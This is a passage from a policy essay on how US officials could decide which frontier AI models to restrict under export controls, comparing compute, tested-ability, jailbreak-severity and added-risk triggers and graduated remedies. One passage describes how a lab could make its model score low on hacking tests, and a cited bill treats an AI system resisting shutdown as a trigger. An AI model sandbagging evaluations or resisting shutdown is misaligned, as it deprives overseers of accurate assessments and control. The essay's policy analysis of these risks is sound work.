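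The developer counted the training operations itself. It could also classify its own model or ask for an opinion from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. The count included later rounds of training but not collecting and preparing data, so a lab might have had a large model write training examples for a smaller one and argued that only the smaller model's training counted. A lab could also have started from published weights and added up to 2 × 10^25 operations of its own without losing the exemption for open models.

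Still, compute has one big advantage over the other triggers. Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so a lab would know months ahead whether it would need a licence. Nobody would have to judge at short notice how serious a jailbreak was.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on November 19, 2026 a new regulation formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). In the new regulation, BIS acknowledged that the old rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Even if BIS had enforced it, the old rule would not have stopped the launch of Fable 5, because it placed no new restrictions on using models through apps and online interfaces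 and exempted the foreign employees of American companies.

BIS still uses computing power as a trigger, but for hardware. Under the November regulation, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a threshold, roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. This partly closes a gap in the chip rules that had let companies rent access to chips they could not import. The requirement does not depend on any model's abilities.

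### Models that stay under the threshold

Two weeks after BIS removed the threshold, Anthropic disclosed figures that cast doubt on any rule of this kind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The post also quotes the company as saying that many models used "considerably less".

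Because Kaplan said "most," his statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the LessWrong post. If they did, which is only a guess, the old threshold would have covered the two models that Lutnick restricted and missed many of Anthropic's others.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded from the figures that a training threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Since June it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of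 its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

Anthropic's argument is more credible because the rule it supports would burden the company. But labs keep their compute figures secret, so Anthropic can't know how many rival models would fall between the two thresholds, and outsiders can't check its own numbers. The disclosure supports a more limited conclusion, that a compute threshold would treat labs unequally if they differ in efficiency. If two labs had equally dangerous models, the less efficient one could need a licence when the other didn't.

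OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring training by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss means better prediction. Labs would agree on common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki wanted to slow the whole field when necessary, not to control exports, but officials could use loss in the same way as compute.

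Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss is a useful research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit, partly because it ignores reinforcement learning. In the figures he published, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general index of ability. The later o3 had almost the same loss, 0.902, and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

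Loss is also hard to compare between companies. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores vary with the data a lab tests on and with its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. Officials would have to make every lab use the same text and correct for differences in tokenizers, and they would still miss whatever the model learned afterwards.

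Compute could still work as a screen. If a lab used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, officials could require the lab to submit it for testing and use the results to decide whether to restrict it. Mistakes would then do less damage, since a harmless model would be tested unnecessarily but stay on sale. A very efficient lab could still train a dangerous model below the threshold, so officials would also need the power to test a smaller model when they had evidence that it was dangerous.

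### Tested ability

Examiners could give every model the same hacking tasks and restrict the models that solve more than a set number, instead of measuring training. They would switch the safeguards off to find out what the model itself can do. Testing without safeguards is the right measure if officials are worried about theft of the weights. Kaplan also prefers measures taken after training, including a general index of ability, combined with other checks such as outside auditors. For a control meant to prevent cyberattacks, a hacking test is better than a general index because a model can be good at chemistry or essays without being any more useful to a hacker.

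Executive Order 14409 uses ability as a trigger, measured by a classified hacking benchmark. A high score triggers early testing rather than a licence requirement, though officials could attach one to the same score. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for labs to train their models on the answers, but also prevents them from checking their own scores.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. The article proposed using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from developers. They would add time and cost, but they already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.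 CAISI also has an independence problem, because it belongs to the department that issues the licences. The UK's AI Security Institute has no such role in American export control, but it can test only what labs agree to give it.

Labs normally want high benchmark scores, but if a high score triggered a licence requirement, some would want to score low. A lab could give examiners a version without its best tools, limit how long the model works on each answer, or train it to fail on familiar types of task. A lab could also score low by removing hacking material from its training data, which would be welcome because it might make the model safer. Examiners would have to distinguish this from the other methods, probably by testing the model with the lab's own tools and giving it some further training on hacking.

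They would also have to agree on how many attempts to allow, because otherwise two honest examiners could report different scores for the same model. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each task on any single try, it will solve about 10 tasks out of 100 with one try at each, but about 65 with ten tries at each if one success is enough.

An ability trigger would apply to the labs with the strongest models, regardless of their safeguards. It would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same, which is reasonable for exports of weights but not for remote access.

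### How well safeguards hold

Officials could instead act when a lab's safeguards fail. The simplest rule, under which any jailbreak triggers a control, would apply to every large lab, as Anthropic argued in June. The results would also depend on how many people test each model. A popular model attracts more attackers, researchers and rivals than an obscure one, so people would report more jailbreaks of it even if it were better protected.

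A trigger based on safeguards would give labs reasons to filter too much or too little. It would also let them block only the exact bypass technique described in a report and leave similar ones unblocked. An open-weight developer could meet the test on release day with excellent safeguards, but anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Unless officials gave open models no credit for safeguards, the trigger would favour the developers with the least control over misuse.

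A better version would measure how serious a jailbreak is. The scale that Anthropic began drafting in June with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others rates each one on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. It scores high if it unlocks abilities that would significantly speed up even an expert.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
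- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A single prompt that works first time scores high, while one that needs skilled work and many retries scores low.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could obtain the technique. One that is already online scores high.

Anthropic expected to change the draft as more partners commented. It planned to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to reports, and promised to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. The outline it published on June 30 had no numerical grades, no rule for combining the four scores and no level at which a government should step in.

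How officials combine the scores would matter a great deal. Suppose they graded each criterion from 1 to 5 and added the grades. A famous jailbreak that worked on every task at the first attempt, but gave attackers only what free tools already provide, would score 1 + 5 + 5 + 5, or 16 out of 20, despite adding almost nothing to the danger. Officials could avoid this by requiring a minimum capability gain before they considered the other three criteria.

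The scale also measures the risk from criminals better than the risk from foreign governments. An amateur needs a jailbreak that is easy to find and use, but a military intelligence service can employ skilled people to discover its own techniques and retry them for weeks. Low scores for ease and discoverability would therefore offer little reassurance about such a service. Capability gain and breadth matter most for the risk that Lutnick cited in June.

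Its drafters also have commercial interests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to AI models and would benefit from a scale that rates the usual jailbreaks as minor. But they also know more than most people about what a bypass can do, so officials could use their criteria and let CAISI or an independent laboratory assign the grades.

### Added risk

Examiners can measure added risk directly, by experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI labs, describes how to do this for biological weapons. Researchers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. Examiners could run the same experiment with novice hackers, or with expert hackers if they are worried about intelligence services.

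Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so examiners usually compare models with each other, as Anthropic did with the tasks in Amazon's report. They compare the model under review with the best tools already available, and the result depends heavily on which tools they count. Anthropic's draft scale counts widely available tools, including weaker AI models. These could be closed models from rivals that anyone can subscribe to, as well as models that anyone can download.

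Counting closed models would bring back the problem of timing. Suppose officials restrict Lab A because its model goes far beyond anything available. If they later allow A's model back and Lab B then releases an equally dangerous one, B could argue that its model adds no risk because A's is already available. B would then avoid the control that A had faced for the same ability. Two labs that released their models in the same week could each make this argument about the other. Officials can avoid this by comparing every lab's model only with tools they cannot withdraw, mainly open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

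Developers could manipulate even that comparison. A lab could publish the weights of a slightly weaker model, which would make more capability freely available and so reduce the added risk of the model it sells. Few labs would give away something valuable just to escape control. But officials should not loosen controls on a developer because of a danger it created, and could leave its own open models out when assessing its closed ones.

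### Three triggers and two labs

An invented example shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Examiners give 100 hacking tasks to models from Lab X and Lab Y, first with safeguards off, then with safeguards on and the best jailbreak they can find. They also test the best free model, whose safeguards users can remove.

| | Lab X | Lab Y | Best free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved without safeguards | 80 | 70 | 28 |
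| Tasks solved when jailbroken | 30 | 66 | 28 |
| Lead over the free model when jailbroken | 2 | 38 | Not applicable |
| Trigger: a jailbreak exists | Caught | Caught | Outside export law |
| Trigger: at least 75 without safeguards | Caught | Not caught | Outside export law |
| Trigger: at least 10 above the free model when jailbroken | Not caught | Caught | Outside export law |

X has the stronger model and much better safeguards. Even when jailbroken, the model solves only 30 tasks, probably because its filters still block most of the dangerous steps. A jailbreak defeats Y's safeguards and gives an attacker nearly everything the model can do.

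All three triggers are neutral because they apply the same rule to X and Y without naming any company. But the ability trigger applies only to X, and the added-risk trigger applies only to Y. X would lobby for the added-risk trigger and Y for the ability trigger, and each could sincerely call its choice fair.

The choice should depend on how officials think a hostile user will get the model. For ordinary subscribers, the jailbroken score matters, because an attacker has to get through the safeguards. On that score, X adds 2 tasks to what is freely available and Y adds 38. For someone who steals the weights or receives a copy, the score without safeguards matters, and X adds 52 tasks and Y adds 42. Officials could therefore apply the same limit of 10 added tasks to both routes. Both labs would then need a licence to export weights, but only Y would need one to offer remote access.

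A control on remote access based on X's score of 80 would be hard to justify, since subscribers can't get that ability. The argument for one is that someone might find a much better jailbreak after officials have let millions of people use the stronger model. That worry is real, but officials could address it without taking the model off the market in advance, by requiring X to report new jailbreaks and to remain able to withdraw the model quickly.

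### How many tasks are enough

The scores in the example are estimates, and another 100 tasks of the same kind would give slightly different numbers. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For the gap between two models on independent tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n, where n is the number of tasks and p and q are the shares each model solves.

For X's jailbroken model, p is 0.30, and for the free model, q is 0.28. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 6.4 percentage points, three times the 2-point gap, so X's model could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 points below the free model to about 15 points above it. If the true gap were 2 points, chance alone would push the measured gap to 10 or more in roughly 12% of tests, and X would then need a licence. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 2.0 points and the plausible range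 narrows to about −2 to 6 points, which puts X safely below the limit.

Even with 100 tasks, Y's 38-point lead has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a true lead near 10 points is implausible.

The ability trigger has the same weakness. A model that truly solves 80% of such tasks will score below 75 on about 9% of 100-task tests, and one that truly solves 70% will score 75 or more on about 16% of them. The 10-point gap between X and Y without safeguards could be mostly chance. A lab could exploit this by asking for another test each time its model scored 75 or more. If X took five tests with fresh tasks and needed to score below 75 only once, it would succeed about 37% of the time.

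Officials would therefore have to decide in advance how many tasks and attempts to allow and how to treat uncertain results. They could restrict a model only when they were confident that its lead exceeded 10 points, which would favour developers, or whenever they could not rule out such a lead, which would favour caution. On 100 tasks, X would be restricted under the second rule but not the first. Applying one rule to X and the other to Y would be inconsistent, even if both tests had the same tasks and the same limit.

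More tasks help only if they are truly different. Examiners learn little more from ten versions of a puzzle about the same software flaw than from one. They can also reduce the error by giving every model the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose that, out of just 100 tasks, X and the free model both solve 26, only X solves another 4, and only the free model solves another 2. The scores are still 30 and 28, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 2.4 points because the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

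The same gap in points can also represent different amounts of danger. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no test of AI ability has a scale on which each extra point represents the same improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. X's 2 extra tasks could be trivial, or they could be the only 2 that involve taking over a defended network. Officials should therefore list a few abilities that would each trigger a control, however small the total lead. Examiners would need to test each ability many times, because a single success may be a fluke.

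### Unequal effort

The scores also depend on how hard the examiners try. X's score of 30 reflects the best jailbreak they found in the time they had, and an attacker with more time might do better. If ten more days of work raised X's score to 45, X would be 17 points above the free model, and the control would apply to it only because the examiners had worked longer.

Examiners will most likely test a model harder if its lab helps them, as Anthropic has promised to do. If another lab offers only a login and a week of testing, examiners will probably find fewer holes in its model, and it will look safer. A control based on those results would punish the more open company. To compare models fairly, examiners would need the same hours, computing budget and access for each one, and similar skill. If a lab refused that access, they could assume that a jailbreak would unlock everything its model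 can do, which would remove the advantage of refusing.

The published tests fall far short of justifying different treatment for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Testers found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within hours and none of Fable 5 before its launch, but different people did the work under different conditions. The UK institute's own results for both models are easier to compare, but the institute would also have to publish the hours and access it had in each case before those results could justify different treatment.

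An outside report creates a similar imbalance. If Amazon gives officials a jailbreak of one lab's model, those officials know more about that lab than about any other. They could correct this by trying the same technique, adapted where necessary, on every comparable model within a few days and spending the same number of hours on each.

### Thresholds that go stale

Soon after the 2025 rule appeared, the law firm Gibson Dunn predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that BIS would raise the 10^26 threshold over time. Anthropic now wants other regulators to use a lower one. Both positions make sense because they serve different aims. Officials who want to cover only the few largest models have to raise the threshold as labs train bigger ones. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found that better software lets labs reach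 the same ability with less compute, so covering every model above a fixed level of danger means lowering the threshold. BIS would have to choose one aim before it could update the number consistently.

A fixed ability score becomes outdated in the other direction, covering more developers as models improve. A limit of 75 tasks might cover one lab this spring, four labs by autumn and a free model the following year. From then on, officials would be restricting American companies for an ability that anyone could download. This could happen quickly, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

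A limit on added risk adjusts automatically as free models improve, provided someone keeps testing them. In the example, the control would stop applying to Y as soon as a free model solved 57 of the tasks, because Y's lead would fall to 9. The rule would also become more permissive as the world became more dangerous. That is acceptable for export control, which can't recall a free model, but officials would need other measures to deal with the remaining danger, such as helping hospitals and power companies repair their software.

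It would also stop working if the test became too easy. Once a free model solves more than 90 of the 100 tasks, no other model can be 10 tasks ahead of it, even if it is much better. GPT-6 Astra has already reached the maximum score on ExploitBench. Examiners would have to add harder tasks regularly, run every controlled model and the best free models on the new set, and apply any change in the results to all the labs on the same day. If they retested only the newest model, an older one could stay controlled for months after it had stopped adding risk.

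## Who loses access, how quickly, and what lesser measures exist

Once a model meets the trigger for controls, officials still have to decide whose access to stop and how soon. Lutnick's June letter covered only foreign persons and took effect at once, but Anthropic also cut off American customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality and no time to build one. A lab could have complied without cutting off Americans if it already had a working check or had a few months' notice to build one. Axios reported that users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

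The restriction by nationality may have been a by-product of the law Lutnick used. The legal scholar Théodore Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, Americans included. Export control was the strongest power available to them, but it covers what foreigners receive, not what Americans do at home. In the 1990s the US likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans used it freely. If Christakis is right, the letter achieved its purpose only because Anthropic couldn't apply it as written. A lab that knew its users' citizenship could have kept the models on sale to Americans.

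### What checking nationality would take

Citizenship is hardest to check in a consumer app. Anthropic already verified some users through a contractor, Persona, which asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists passports, driving licences and national identity cards among the accepted documents. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* pointed out that driving licences in most states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. To apply the June rule, Anthropic would have had to insist on a US passport or a permanent resident's green card. Americans without a passport could offer a birth certificate, but it has no photo to compare with the selfie.

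The rule also allowed no errors. If 10 million foreign users tried the check and it wrongly passed one in a thousand, Anthropic would have made 10,000 unlicensed exports. A verified American could also share a password with a foreign friend. Checking everyone's citizenship would probably have taken longer than the 18 days the control lasted. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would look for under-age users and named Persona as its partner four months later. One of its engineers said that check would affect only a small subset of users.

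Anthropic can confirm a business customer's legal name, address and registration number, but these don't show the nationality of the people using the account. American employers could sort their own staff, since they record whether new hires are citizens, permanent residents or visa holders. However, Greenberg Traurig warned clients that logins are only part of the problem, because internal tools and automated agents also send requests to the model. If a Canadian contractor reports a bug and a software agent passes the report to Fable 5, the contractor may have used the model without opening an account. A shop that uses Claude for customer support knows even less about its visitors than an employer knows about its staff.

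Customers can also buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic would then depend on the cloud company to check its own customers. Some of those customers build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic would also depend on them to check theirs. Restoring access through these channels also took longer. On June 30, Anthropic promised Fable 5 to its direct users the next day, but to cloud customers only "as quickly as possible".

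A lab can identify its foreign staff within hours because it already holds their immigration records. The harm to the lab comes from losing their work. According to Axios, many of Anthropic's foreign-born employees need its models, though the rule did not apply to those who had become citizens or permanent residents. Until June 30, engineers on visas could not use Fable 5 without a licence, even though officials wanted its safeguards repaired.

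### Equal terms and unequal costs

One sentence in a letter can therefore give a lab a week of paperwork or shut down its whole consumer business, depending on whom it sells to, who resells its models, whom it employs and whether it already checks identities. OpenAI also uses Persona for identity checks, according to Gizmodo, so it and Anthropic would start from similar positions, while a new company might have no checks in place.

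Neutrality is better judged by whether every lab faces the same terms than by whether every lab bears the same burden. Equalizing the burden would require officials to be most lenient with the lab that found verification most expensive. That would usually be a lab with millions of subscribers, where a foreign intelligence officer could most easily get an account unnoticed, so much of the extra cost reflects extra risk.

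But equal terms are fair only if labs have time to prepare for them. Before June 12, labs had little reason to collect proof of citizenship, because BIS's published opinions suggested that selling remote access was not an export. Anthropic was hurt by a business design that had been lawful, as far as anyone could tell, until that evening. If BIS had announced the rule six months ahead, a lab that still chose not to identify its users would have had little reason to complain about the consequences.

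Small companies have a better argument for special treatment, since a large lab can spread the cost of verification over far more customers. Two House bills introduced in July treat size differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would increase a developer's routine duties, such as annual audits, with its revenue and spending, but it would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its income. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would initially cover only companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, so a smaller lab with an equally dangerous model would be exempt even from emergency orders. A developer's small size is a good reason to reduce its paperwork, but officials can't judge from it what a model could do in an attacker's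 hands.

### Four ways to draw the line

Officials could cut off all foreign persons, people in listed countries, named organisations, or everyone except approved partners. Each option requires different checks and leads to different errors.

| Who loses access | What the lab must check | Harmless users it excludes | Dangerous users it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign persons | Every user's citizenship or residence status | Allied hospitals and defenders, foreign staff | American criminals |
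| People in listed countries | Location, payment and phone details | Ordinary residents of those countries | Agents working from elsewhere |
| Listed end users | Names against a list | Few, if the list is accurate | Anyone using a front company or false name |
| Everyone except approved partners | Whether the customer is on the list | Nearly all customers, American or foreign | Misusers inside approved organisations |

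Christakis calls nationality a poor proxy for dangerous use, because the June letter did not restrict an American cybercriminal but shut out a French expert defending a power grid. The department could reply that it was worried about foreign military intelligence, not crime. That answers the point about the criminal, but the French expert would still have lost access for no good reason.

A country list would be much easier to apply. Labs already collect billing and location details, and Axios reported that Anthropic was keeping foreign adversaries out of its models before the letter arrived. Requiring every lab to do the same would change little for most of them. It would also stop few spies, because they can rent a server in another country. Officials would still face accusations of favouritism, this time between countries. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove objects that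 the Commerce Department made the United Arab Emirates eligible for certain licence-free exports without justifying the decision or giving evidence that the country had fully ended technology cooperation with China.

If officials publish a list of organisations, every lab can screen for the same names on the same day. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that on June 8 the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies to nearly 200. That list does not itself ban exports, but a separate BIS list, the Entity List, triggers licence requirements. Published lists can be incomplete. In a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, two sources said that a committee of several departments had approved companies for the Entity List and that Commerce had not published their names. Screening by name also works better for shipments of machinery than for subscriptions, because an intelligence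 officer will not sign up under their unit's name.

### Getting onto an approved list

The June 26 letter reversed the default by barring everyone from Mythos 5 except the organisations in its annex and Anthropic's own staff. It also allowed access for the listed organisations' foreign employees, which solved the nationality problem. A Canadian engineer at a listed company could use the model without proving anything to Anthropic, because the company had already vetted its staff.

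But nationality still mattered, because every organisation on the list was American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted. A French citizen could use Mythos 5 at a listed company in New York but not while defending a hospital in Lyon. Officials had some reason for this, since it is much harder to inspect a foreign organisation or prosecute it for passing the model on. That would justify stricter conditions for allied institutions, but hardly justifies excluding them all.

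Nobody published the criteria for access. Lutnick wrote of "trusted partners", and an Anthropic spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, that the group consisted of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A water company that wanted to join could not have learned from either description what it needed to show or whom to ask. The Center for American Progress warned that a president could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The example was hypothetical, and there is no evidence that anything like it has happened, but outsiders would have no way to detect it.

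Keeping a separate list for each lab creates another inconsistency. In late June, far more organisations could use Mythos 5 than GPT-5.6. If a power company was fit to use one, officials would need a reason to keep it from the other. They could avoid the problem with a single list for all models above a given level of ability, open to any organisation that met published conditions. These might cover its need for the model, its security, its owners and its willingness to keep records of use. Officials would then have to justify any difference between two labs' customers by something about the labs themselves, such as weak protection of the model weights.

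An approved list is also expensive for labs if it lasts. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argues that labs earn back their costs in the few months before rivals catch up, and that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve 100 approved companies. According to Stratfor, OpenAI accepted its own limited release but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI has money at stake, but its argument is good, because sales to an approved list can't support a company that planned to sell worldwide. A list can still keep hospitals and banks supplied during a repair.

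### Measures short of a shutdown

Before cutting off a whole model, officials could have tried milder measures in June. From the mildest to the most severe, their options were:

- Send Anthropic the evidence in writing and ask it to search its records. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three, so the records should have shown whether anyone else had used the technique.
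- Set a deadline for a repair. The new filter took more than two weeks to arrive, so three weeks might have been reasonable.
- Block one function. Fable 5 already passed suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic could have sent it all programming work until the repair was ready. Programmers would have lost a better model, but people using Fable 5 for translation or legal research would have noticed nothing.
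- Limit the model to vetted organisations, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 on June 26.
- Suspend it for everyone.

Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) contains the most developed proposal for graduated measures. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, wants a new agency to match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer would have to narrow access and keep fuller records. If people could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, the agency would restrict the model until the developer fixed the problem. Only an acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order. The same process would apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other developer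 whose model raised similar questions.

Rasser's scale would not have settled the June dispute by itself, but both sides would have known what they had to prove. Anthropic thought Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, which would call for a patch, while officials thought Amazon had opened up Mythos's abilities, which would call for a restriction. Rasser proposes an emergency review within 72 hours and a written decision within 30 days, with any order lapsing if the agency misses its deadlines. Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough because examiners would only have to check one specific claim against results they already held from testing the model before release.

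That answer works only for labs the government has already tested. Rasser lists CAISI agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but not Meta. Without earlier results, examiners would need longer, and a cautious official might restrict the model in the meantime. The lab would have good grounds for complaint if the government had never offered to test its models, but little if it had refused testing.

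The two House bills would also allow partial measures. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials writing the rules would consider whether labs should be able to slow a system down, disable one ability or return users to an earlier version. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could apply only to certain people, uses or channels of access, or only while a stated safeguard was missing. The order would have to state a timetable for compliance, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would remove the danger. Lutnick's June 12 letter applied "until further notice".

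Some labs will have fewer options than others. A lab that deletes conversations at once can't search them for signs of an attack, and a lab with only one model can't move users to another. An open-weight developer can't monitor or replace copies that other people have downloaded. Officials applying one standard could therefore treat two equally dangerous models differently, suspending one and only requiring a patch for the other. This would be fair if labs knew in advance which precautions would lead to a milder response, because each could then decide whether to keep records or an older model.

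### When officials need to act at once

Milder measures take time, and an attacker may need only a few hours. If a criminal group were using a bypass to break into power companies, a three-week deadline would be far too long. Even a private warning carries some risk, because more people learn of the bypass before anyone has closed it. A later shutdown can't take back attack code people have already obtained. Christakis criticises both the secrecy of the June order and its distinction between Americans and foreigners, but still thinks European authorities would have felt pressure to act on a credible warning of the same kind.

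Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government needs some power to block or temporarily restrict a model. The disagreement is about how much evidence officials need before using that power. A three-day stop does much less harm than a three-week one, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence. Officials should have to produce better evidence the longer they keep the model offline.

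The bills set a high bar for the first step. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to find a present or impending risk that a model would contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Amazon's report, as Anthropic and Moussouris described it, fell far short of that. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order could come only after certain incidents outside testing, such as a system resisting shutdown or causing at least $100 million in unintended damage. A bypass that researchers had only demonstrated would not count, however dangerous it was. Officials would therefore have to wait for an attack even if they had good evidence that one was possible.

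Time limits alone would not have shortened the June shutdown, because the control lasted 18 days and the proposed limits are longer. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, and the secretary could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger was too immediate. Rasser would allow 30 days for a written decision.

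Rasser's 72-hour review would have made more difference, but the article places the temporary remedy after the review, so a dangerous bypass could stay open for three days. Officials could close that gap by stopping the model first and starting the 72 hours immediately. In June the 72 hours would have ended on Monday, June 15, the day Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department. By then examiners would have had to show that the bypass gave users abilities that Opus 4.8 and rival models lacked. If they could not, Fable 5 could have returned that evening, with its programming requests going to Opus 4.8, more than two weeks before it did.

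## Private letter, published rule or act of Congress

Lutnick restricted Fable 5 the same day officials first raised the bypass with Anthropic. He could move that fast because he did not have to publish his reasons, get other departments to agree or decide what to do about Anthropic's rivals. A published rule or an act of Congress usually takes longer, but anyone can read it and ask whether officials have applied it to every lab.

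### How an is-informed letter works

BIS often sends an is-informed letter because it has information about the buyer that the seller can't get. If intelligence officers learn that a trading firm in Dubai buys parts for the Russian army, BIS can warn the one American supplier that has an order from the firm. Publishing the reason might expose the source, and the supplier's competitors don't need a warning about a customer they have never dealt with.

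Lutnick used the same tool in June for a reason that mostly concerned the product. Other labs sold similar products, so a letter to one company no longer covered everyone in the same position. He could instead have described a class of models in the Federal Register under the same power, because the military-intelligence clause he relied on lets BIS give notice by amending the published regulations.

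Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the use of a private letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said the letter had not gone through an interagency review and the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review companies' applications for export licences. If Anthropic had applied in June to serve a German hospital, those departments could have given their views on that hospital, but Commerce alone could decide that hospitals needed a licence.

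White House officials took part informally by joining the calls and talks with Anthropic, but Commerce did not need anyone else's formal agreement. A formal review might have helped with consistency, because another department could have asked why a rival's model was exempt. It would not have guaranteed neutrality, because the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

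Kessler could have pointed out that letters are easier to undo than published rules. Lutnick withdrew the June control with another letter after 18 days, whereas BIS took about 18 months to remove the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

### The House members' question

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked most directly about consistency in their fifth question: "Has the Department evaluated all models against the same standard?" If it had, they wanted the results. They also asked who had prepared the technical evaluations, what would lead the department to lift the control and who would decide. Rep. Liccardo's office published the letter.

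The members asked for a response by June 26, and there is no public record of one. The department may have answered privately. Secrecy would have been a weak reason for not answering, because the members offered a classified meeting.

The department probably had some of the evidence it needed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments. But the department would have needed comparable results for each lab's strongest model. Without them, it would have had to explain why it restricted one model before testing the others. An emergency could excuse doing so for a few days.

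Kessler testified a month later that the government "makes its own independent assessments of the risks of frontier models". That would be true whether CAISI used one standard for every lab or a different one for each, so his testimony did not settle the matter. A common standard at CAISI also might not last. Congress has never established CAISI in law, so a future commerce secretary could change its job or close it.

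### How BIS moved from letters to rules on chips

BIS has turned private letters into a general rule before. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia's main rival, AMD, received a similar notice. Nvidia, a publicly traded company, told investors within days. On October 7, six weeks later, BIS released a rule that set performance limits for every company's chips, so any chipmaker could check its own products against them.

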